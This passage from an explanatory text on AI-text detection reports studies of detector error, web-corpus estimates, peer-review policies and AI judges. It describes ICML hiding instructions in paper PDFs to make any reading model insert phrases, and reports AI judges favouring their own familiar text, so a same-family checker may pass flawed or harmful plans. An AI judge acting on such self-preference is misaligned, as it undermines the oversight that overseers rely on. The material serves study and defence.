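Since R − f is less than one, F − f is smaller than π. The argument requires the false-positive rate to be the same for old and new human-written articles. Brooks and colleagues say it may be higher for the old ones, because more heavily edited articles tended to get slightly higher AI scores, and because Binoculars' scoring models were trained on Wikipedia and so may have memorised some older articles. Either effect would make the thresholds stricter than necessary for new articles and the estimate too low.

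Brooks and colleagues didn't estimate recall, because they had no articles known to be machine-written. The overlap between the detectors allows a rough estimate, in the same way that ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Both tools flagged 45 of the same English articles, compared with about five expected if their flags were independent. Subtracting about 29 false positives from each tool's total leaves 127 correct flags for GPTZero and 67 for Binoculars. If the tools miss articles independently, GPTZero's recall is 45/67, or 67%, and the total number of machine-written articles is about 127/0.67, or 190, which is 6.5% of the new articles. In practice detectors tend to miss the same texts, so the true share could be higher.

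Brooks and colleagues also read the 45 articles. Eight promoted a business, website or other organisation, and another eight pushed a political viewpoint. The English articles that either tool flagged had 0.67 footnotes per sentence, compared with 0.97 for all new articles. A developer might want to leave out many of the flagged articles for their poor quality alone.

### Correcting for detector error

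Solving the same equation for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (F − f) / (R − f).

If a detector flags 6% of a corpus, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 80%, the estimated share is 0.05/0.79, or about 6.3%. With the same flag rate and false-positive rate, a different recall can change the answer greatly:

| Recall | Estimated machine-written share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.1% |
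| 80% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 26.3% |
| 10% | 55.6% |

If recall is unknown, the flag rate shows only that the machine-written share is at least 5.1%. Recall is often unknown because likelihood detectors can fail on text from newer models. If recall falls to the false-positive rate, the detector flags human and machine text equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

Trends in the flag rate can also mislead. Suppose the machine-written share doubles from 6.3% to 12.7% while new models cut the detector's recall from 80% to 40%. The flag rate stays at about 6%, so the corpus appears unchanged.

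The false-positive rate matters most when machine text is rare. In the first example, a rate of 3% instead of 1% would lower the estimate from 6.3% to 3.9%.

### Estimates for the web in 2026

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive whose text many developers use for training. It scored the pages with Open Pangram, a trained classifier. In July 2026, about 10% showed strong signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third. The overall figure is lower because much of the web predates ChatGPT.

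Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, give a much higher figure. Using 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, they estimate that a model had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was 30% on .com sites but 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The overall share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

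Both studies used Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They calculate that without that minimum length, the classifier would flag 13% to 19% of English-language pages. That is still above Pew's 10%, so the minimum length doesn't explain the whole gap.

They estimated false-positive rates from 30 snapshots taken before 2022. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those snapshots, although they had set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. A detector's false-positive rate can therefore be much higher on the web than on the benchmark used to calibrate it.

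Recall was harder to estimate, because nobody has a labelled sample of machine-written web pages. Visokay and colleagues also ran Binoculars on pages with English text. It had caught 34% to 73% of machine text in benchmarks, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. They estimated with a statistical model that Binoculars performed close to chance on web pages from before 2022. So the estimate of 24% depends mostly on one classifier.

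The estimate also depends on how that classifier's error rates have changed, so the real uncertainty is much wider than the published interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. That interval comes from the main analysis, which assumes a single shift after 2021. Assuming no shift raises the estimate to 27.7%, while a pilot analysis that let the false-positive rate drift gradually lowered it to between 9% and 22%. A rising flag rate can mean more machine text or more false positives, and it's impossible to tell which from the data because every recent snapshot contains some machine text.

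### Resampling the training data

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, 2025) tested whether a detector can protect a model from collapse when the training data isn't labelled as human-written or machine-written. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles over successive generations, as Shumailov and colleagues had done with OPT-125m.

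With purely synthetic training data, the damage depended on the sampling method. After nine further generations, GPT-2's perplexity on real text rose from 29 to 59 when sampling from the full distribution, and to 48 with top-50 sampling. SmolLM2's rose from 13 to only 15 with full sampling, but to 24 at a temperature of 0.9.

They then mixed human text back in and used a detector to choose the training texts. It was a trained classifier rather than a likelihood score, partly because a filter for training data has to be fast. Its AUROC was 0.986 on text like its training data, and 0.943 on unfamiliar kinds of human writing and text from GPT-4. If q(xᵢ) is the probability it gives that text xᵢ is machine-written, the text's weight is

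wᵢ = (1 − q(xᵢ))ᵇ / Σⱼ (1 − q(xⱼ))ᵇ.

A larger b favours human-looking texts more strongly. With b = 2, texts with machine probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.95 have relative weights of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.0025. The program draws texts at random according to these weights until it has 1.5 times as many texts as the original pool, using no text more than 10 times. Unlike a threshold filter, this method rarely excludes a doubtful text completely.

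When half the pool was human text, models trained on the whole pool got worse over the generations, while models trained on the resampled data didn't. GPT-2's final perplexity was 26% lower with resampling when its text was generated by full sampling, but only 4% lower with top-50 sampling. For SmolLM2, the reductions were 1% to 3%. Most of these gains are small, partly because the human text already limited the decline.

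Models trained on the resampled set did better than models trained on the human texts alone, which Drayson and colleagues take as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But the resampled set was three times as large as the human half of the pool, so if the human-only models saw each text just once, extra training could explain some of the advantage.

Detection was also fairly easy in the experiment because all the synthetic text came from two small models. A developer filtering a new web crawl would face text from many larger models, including some missing from the detector's training data. The results may also not carry over to pretraining, since Drayson and colleagues fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones.

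### What a filter removes

A simpler filter deletes everything the detector flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, 100 of them machine-written, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would leave 20 machine-written documents and 855 human-written ones, so the machine-written share would fall from 10% to 20/875, or about 2.3%. If recall were only 20%, the filter would still delete 45 human-written documents, but the machine-written share would fall only to 8.6%.

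Losing 5% of the human documents might not matter if they were a random sample. But false-positive rates vary with the kind of page and the detector, as Visokay and colleagues found on English-language pages from before 2022:

| Kind of page | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
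| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

A Binoculars filter would remove short pages about five times as often as long ones. An Open Pangram filter would remove more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages. Bilingual pages made up 41% of the pages with English text in the August 2026 snapshot, and at these false-positive rates, filtering would reduce their share to 34% even if every page were human-written. Site templates seem to cause many of these errors, so a filter could also remove large parts of individual websites.

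Whether filtering narrows the corpus depends on which human writing the detector mistakes for machine text. A likelihood filter removes predictable writing, such as recipes and legal formulas, and texts its scoring model has memorised. The remaining text may be more varied in its wording but contain fewer examples of those genres. Small groups of writers are at greater risk. If non-native speakers wrote 1% of the human documents, and the filter removed half of theirs but 4.5% of the rest, their share would fall to about 0.5%. Model collapse is a concern because it causes this kind of loss, but the filter would cause it in a single step.

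Drayson and colleagues' experiments couldn't have shown such a loss, because all their human text came from Wikipedia. A developer could test for it by running the filter on web pages from before 2022 and seeing whether the mix of languages, genres and websites changes. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of page would even out the losses, but it would let through more machine text on pages where detection is hard. It would also protect only the kinds of writing the developer had thought to separate.

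## Peer reviews, human raters and AI judges

Mistakes about individual texts matter more when a detector is supposed to protect human judgement than when it filters millions of web pages. Conferences send papers to reviewers because they want experts' opinions, and AI companies pay people to rate a model's answers because they want a check that doesn't come from a model. If a reviewer or rater hands the work to a chatbot, the result still looks like a human judgement. Companies also openly use models as judges. Such a judge may favour text it can easily predict, and likelihood detectors measure that same predictability.

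### A benchmark of AI-written reviews

The benchmark in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* has 788,984 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. People wrote half of the reviews, and five models wrote the rest. Each model received the paper, the conference's guidelines and the verdict of a matching human review, so that its review would support the same verdict.

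The team compared their detector, Anchor, with 18 existing ones. They set the thresholds on a separate group of ICLR reviews and tested only on human reviews from before ChatGPT. The table shows recall at target false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1%.

| Detector | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 63.5%, 88.8% | 59.7%, 86.5% | 59.6%, 81.8% |
| Binoculars | 17.1%, 45.2% | 61.5%, 85.5% | 43.5%, 77.0% |
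| GLTR | 0.1%, 5.7% | 0.5%, 12.4% | 0.0%, 1.8% |
| DetectGPT | 0.1%, 2.3% | 0.4%, 7.0% | 0.5%, 11.1% |

Plain log-likelihood never caught more than 1% of the reviews, even at the looser threshold. Fast-DetectGPT caught 10.3% of Gemini's reviews and under 1% of the reviews from the other two models.

Unlike most detectors, Anchor has access to most of the prompt. Anyone who asks a model to review a paper has to supply the paper, and the conference has it too. Anchor has a model review the same paper, converts both reviews into embeddings, and flags the submitted review if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. When the source model is unknown, it repeats this with several models and flags the review if any similarity exceeds the threshold. This resembles DNA-GPT's regeneration test, but it compares meaning instead of word sequences.

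A person can also write a review much like a model's. Among 32 reviews the team read closely, those by GPT-4o didn't refer to particular sections, tables or related papers, and repeated the same generic criticisms. A hurried human reviewer who makes only the obvious points might come close to Anchor's threshold.

Changing the prompt made little difference to detection. Recall hardly moved when GPT-4o played different types of reviewer, such as a nitpicky one. Telling models to avoid the typical features of AI reviews changed AUROC by at most 0.01.

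Whether Anchor flagged a review depended more on the source of its opinions than on the source of its wording. In one test, GPT-4.1 condensed human reviews into bullet points and then wrote 500 full reviews from the points alone. Anchor caught only 18.6% of these reviews at the 1% target, even though the model had chosen all the wording. This is close to the right behaviour for a conference that wants human opinions and doesn't mind machine wording.

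### Rules that allow polishing

Many conferences let reviewers use a model to polish a review but not to write it. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can tell polished reviews from generated ones. Their 50,156 reviews include human reviews from 2017 or earlier, polished versions of these, and reviews generated by models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the share of each kind that three detectors labelled as AI-written.

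| Detector | Fully AI-written | Human, AI-polished | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 95.8% | 3.4% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 70% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The figures for the two commercial classifiers, Pangram and GPTZero, may slightly overstate their accuracy because the old human reviews are public and could be in the classifiers' training data. Fast-DetectGPT nearly failed in the larger benchmark but was the best of three likelihood detectors in this study, ahead of Binoculars. The two studies used different reviews, generators and thresholds, so neither ranking is safe to generalise.

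Saha and colleagues also gave the scoring models the paper under review. This improved recall but raised the false-positive rate further, perhaps because having the paper makes its technical terms easy to predict in human reviews too.

At an error rate of 3.1%, Pangram would label about 310 of every 10,000 reviews as AI-written even if reviewers had only polished them, as the rules allow. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't enforce a rule that permits only polishing. They add that reviewers can get into trouble by accident, because the model may add points of its own if a reviewer uploads the paper along with the draft or doesn't tell the model to preserve the content. Detectors flag the resulting reviews much more often.

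Pangram's developer found that 21% of about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed signs of AI use, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Saha and colleagues also warn that the widely reported 21% figure probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement.

Their own error rates suggest that polishing explains little of the 21%. If reviewers had polished every review that a model didn't write, Pangram would have wrongly flagged 3.1% of those, and the fully AI-written share would still be about 19%. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes may account for more of the 21%, but Saha and colleagues count those as violations too.

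### What the conferences did

ICLR used detectors to decide which reviews people should look at. It announced in November 2025 that area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, would make the judgements. ICLR's retrospective (2026) describes running two detectors on all the reviews and telling area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely machine-written. The chairs treated a flag as one sign of low quality, much like a review being unusually short.

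Requiring two detectors to flag a review protects reviewers only if the detectors make different mistakes. Two detectors with a 1% false-positive rate each would both flag about 8 of 75,000 human-written reviews if their errors were independent, but 750 if they always erred on the same reviews.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, did not use text detectors. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid text in each paper's PDF instructing any model that read it to include two phrases in the review. The phrases were chosen at random from a list of 170,000.

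Likelihood detectors have to estimate how likely a person would be to write a given text. ICML's organisers picked the phrases at random, so they could calculate how often a person would use both by chance. They estimated a probability of 0.0001 that even one review under the ban would be falsely flagged, and someone also checked each flagged review by hand. The organisers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers. Of these, 398 had to review because they had submitted papers themselves, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers.

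The method's weakness is recall, because it was publicly known for most of the review period and mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the model's answer without reading it closely.

NeurIPS relied more heavily on a detector, Pangram, although for papers instead of reviews. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, required authors to write the text themselves. Pangram divides a paper into windows of text and reports the share it classifies as AI-generated. NeurIPS (2026) found that 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90% with the usual windows of 250 to 350 words, but only 12.7% did with windows of about 100 words. The chairs chose the shorter windows to avoid overstating AI use. They rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, and requested evidence, such as a version history, for another 123. Authors who had declared no AI use, or had made no declaration,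 faced a lower threshold of 50%.

As a check, the chairs ran Pangram with its usual windows on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none scored 50% or more. The true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, or 18 papers in a track of this size. It is probably lower, but the sample was too small to show that.

For 2027, ICLR asks reviewers to submit an unpolished report first and may compare it with the final review. Like a log of the writing process, the unpolished report provides evidence about the draft that the final review can't.

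### When human raters use a model

In alignment tuning, a chat model learns from people's comparisons of its answers. If raters ask a chatbot which answer is better, the model being tuned learns from another model's preferences, which are labeled as human feedback.

Raters who copy a chatbot's judgments do the most damage on errors the chatbot misses. Suppose a rater working alone spots a certain kind of error 80% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters then catches 90% of these errors. If 30% of raters instead copy a chatbot that always misses the error, the chance that a rater spots it falls to 56%, and the majority vote catches only 59%.

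Text detectors can do little about this, because a rating is often a click or a number. They can only be applied when raters write explanations or sample answers, which are often too short to score reliably.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers they paid to summarise research abstracts used a language model. They based the estimate on a text classifier and records of the workers' keystrokes. The keystrokes provide evidence that doesn't depend on wording, because they show whether a worker typed the summary or pasted it. But the task was to write text, which is easier to hand to a chatbot than a quick comparison.

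Newer evidence comes from ICML's reviewers, who also judge other people's work and give it scores. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomised trial there and an anonymous survey with 1,486 respondents. There are now three estimates of how often people broke the ban:

| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | About 1.5% |
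| Survey | Reviewers who reported using a model | 22.5% |
| Pangram | Reviews labelled AI-generated or mixed | 47.8% |

The hidden phrases give a low figure because they catch only one careless kind of use. The survey counts people instead of reviews, and it excluded everyone the hidden phrases had caught. Its figure may also be too low because people don't like to admit breaking rules, even anonymously. Pangram's figure includes any false positives and comes from a sample of a few hundred reviews.

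The randomised part of the trial is more informative than any of these. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers who would accept either policy to the ban and others to limited use, and Kim and colleagues compared the two groups. Pangram labelled 51.8% of reviews as AI-generated or mixed under the ban and 64.6% under the looser policy. False positives should be about equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the 13-point gap. The ban evidently changed reviewers' behaviour, but many ignored it.

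Even a perfect text detector would miss some of the influence models have on reviews, because a model can shape a reviewer's opinion without leaving any trace in the wording. Two-thirds of the surveyed reviewers who described their uses had a model help them understand the paper. The looser policy allowed this, and 91.5% of surveyed reviewers under it reported using a model, but 36.5% admitted to doing something it prohibited.

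Papers under the two policies had nearly identical average scores (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6) and acceptance rates. This is weak evidence that limited assistance from a model doesn't change review outcomes much. It doesn't show that a review written entirely by a model would give the same verdict as a human reviewer's, because the policies changed only some reviewers' behaviour.

Neither study examined people who rate chatbot answers for a living. These raters may have more reason to use a model than peer reviewers do if their pay depends on speed.

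### Judges that favour familiar text

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model compare or score answers instead. One hypothesis about these AI judges is that they give higher marks to text with low perplexity under their own predictions. A simple version is

mark(x) = quality(x) + b · log p_judge(x),

where p_judge(x) is the probability the judge gives to text x, and b is the strength of the bias. Judges would then tend to favour their own answers, because models usually find their own output easy to predict. They would also favour another model's answer if it was equally predictable.

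*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts on chatbot answers with people's. GPT-4 showed a clear preference for its own answers. Models also rated low-perplexity answers, the ones they found more predictable, more highly than people did, whether or not they had written those answers themselves. The human verdicts are an important control because predictable answers may simply be clearer, which people would reward too. But the result is still a correlation, and predictable answers may also share a tone or layout that models reward and people don't.

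Another possible cause is that models recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng fine-tuned models to change how well they identified their own summaries. The better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own summaries. The two explanations overlap, because low perplexity is an obvious clue that a model wrote a text itself. But the perplexity explanation requires fewer assumptions, because a judge could favour familiar text without being able to say who wrote it. Yuan and colleagues' chat models also had no consistent advantage in detecting their own output.

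AI judges can also be lenient regardless of who wrote the text. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, AI reviewers gave higher marks for soundness, presentation and contribution than human reviewers who had made the same overall recommendation. The reviewed papers predated ChatGPT, so the models weren't favouring their own text. High marks alone could come from leniency, so a test for self-preference has to compare how a judge treats different authors.

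If developers train a model against a biased judge, the bias can build up. With the mark above as the reward, and β again as the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal result of alignment tuning is

π(x) ∝ π_base(x) · exp(quality(x)/β) · p_judge(x)^(b/β).

If the judge is the base model, the first and last factors combine into π_base(x)^(1 + b/β). This has the same effect on whole texts as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + b/β). When b is a quarter of β, for example, the effective temperature is 0.8. The trained model's answers become more predictable and less varied, and they score higher without being any better. They should also be easier for likelihood detectors to identify.

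The bias matters for safety when a model checks the work of another model from the same family. The two probably share much of their training data, so the other model's phrasing is likely to be predictable to the checker. The checker may then judge a flawed argument or a harmful plan too favorably, which would add to any errors that both models make because of their similar training. A judge from another family should reduce the problem but may not remove it, since text from one model is often predictable to others. A developer could measure the remaining bias by having several models express the same content and checking whether the judge's verdict changes with the wording.

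### Essays by non-native English writers

People can also write predictable text, and are more likely to if their vocabulary is limited. Liang and colleagues raised this concern in a 2023 study, in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of non-native speakers' essays for the TOEFL English test. Hans and colleagues responded by testing Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners get help with their academic writing. Binoculars was 99.67% accurate, wrongly flagging about one in 300 of these human-written essays.

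These results are compatible because they come from different detectors and different kinds of essays. They don't show whether Binoculars would have done well on the TOEFL essays, or whether the commercial detectors would have done badly on EssayForum. TOEFL test-takers write under time pressure, while people posting on a forum can revise, look words up and write at greater length.

Hans and colleagues also tested Binoculars on grammar-corrected versions of the learners' essays, and it was exactly as accurate as on the originals. This shows that grammatical mistakes have little effect on Binoculars. But correcting the grammar leaves most of the vocabulary and sentence structure in place, so the comparison can't show whether Binoculars flags learners more often than native speakers.

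Binoculars may do better than a plain perplexity threshold, because simple sentences may lower the expected surprise as well as the actual surprise. Settling the question would require running the same detectors on both sets of essays and on native speakers' essays on the same subjects, with thresholds that give equal false-positive rates on other human writing.

### Trained commercial classifiers

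Commercial detectors have improved since 2023. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, University of Chicago, 2025) compared three of them with an open-source classifier based on RoBERTa. The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and matching passages by GPT-4.1, two Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the kinds of writing. For model-written passages that the detectors missed, the range also covers the four models.

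| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 2.0% |
| Originality.AI | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7.0% |
| RoBERTa | 31% to 78% | 0.5% to 51% |

For these figures, Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's best threshold for each kind of writing, using the same passages they tested on. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. An ordinary user couldn't tune a detector this way, though Pangram's error rates on medium and long passages were also close to zero with fixed thresholds.

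The comparison doesn't show that commercial detectors beat open methods in general. The RoBERTa classifier learned from the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, so its failure on 2025 models isn't surprising. The study also didn't include Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT or any other likelihood method. Saha and colleagues' peer-review tests come closer to a direct comparison, and the commercial detectors clearly did better there, but those tests didn't include newer likelihood scores such as CPD.

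### What a flag means for the writer

Even a rare error can be serious for the person it affects. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience. She sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. The client hired someone else and told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit, not the detectors. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. Neither can prove their account. Applicants who aren't told about a flag have no chance to dispute it.

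Flags from several detectors may also be weaker evidence than they seem if the detectors rely on similar features. Human writers used frequent em dashes, lists of three and the word "delve" before language models did. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and one of RAID's creators, told NPR that all three can contribute to a flag.

Published authors face the added problem of memorisation, which Callison-Burch also mentioned. In late 2022 the science writer Janelle Shane tested a passage from her own 2019 book, and a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it. Shane could cite the publication date in her defence, which the author of an unpublished sample can't do. A version history or dated drafts would help if the writer kept them and the editor is willing to look at them.

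Monthly submissions to the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* were about 1,100 in 2021 and had doubled by February 2023, when it had to stop accepting them for a time. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help if editors check the results. He advises that "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." This protects a writer's reputation, but a writer misjudged by a detector still loses the sale.

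The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, compared the atmosphere around detectors to a witch hunt. McGraw has changed how she writes because of it. She avoids certain words and sentence patterns, no longer uses em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human.
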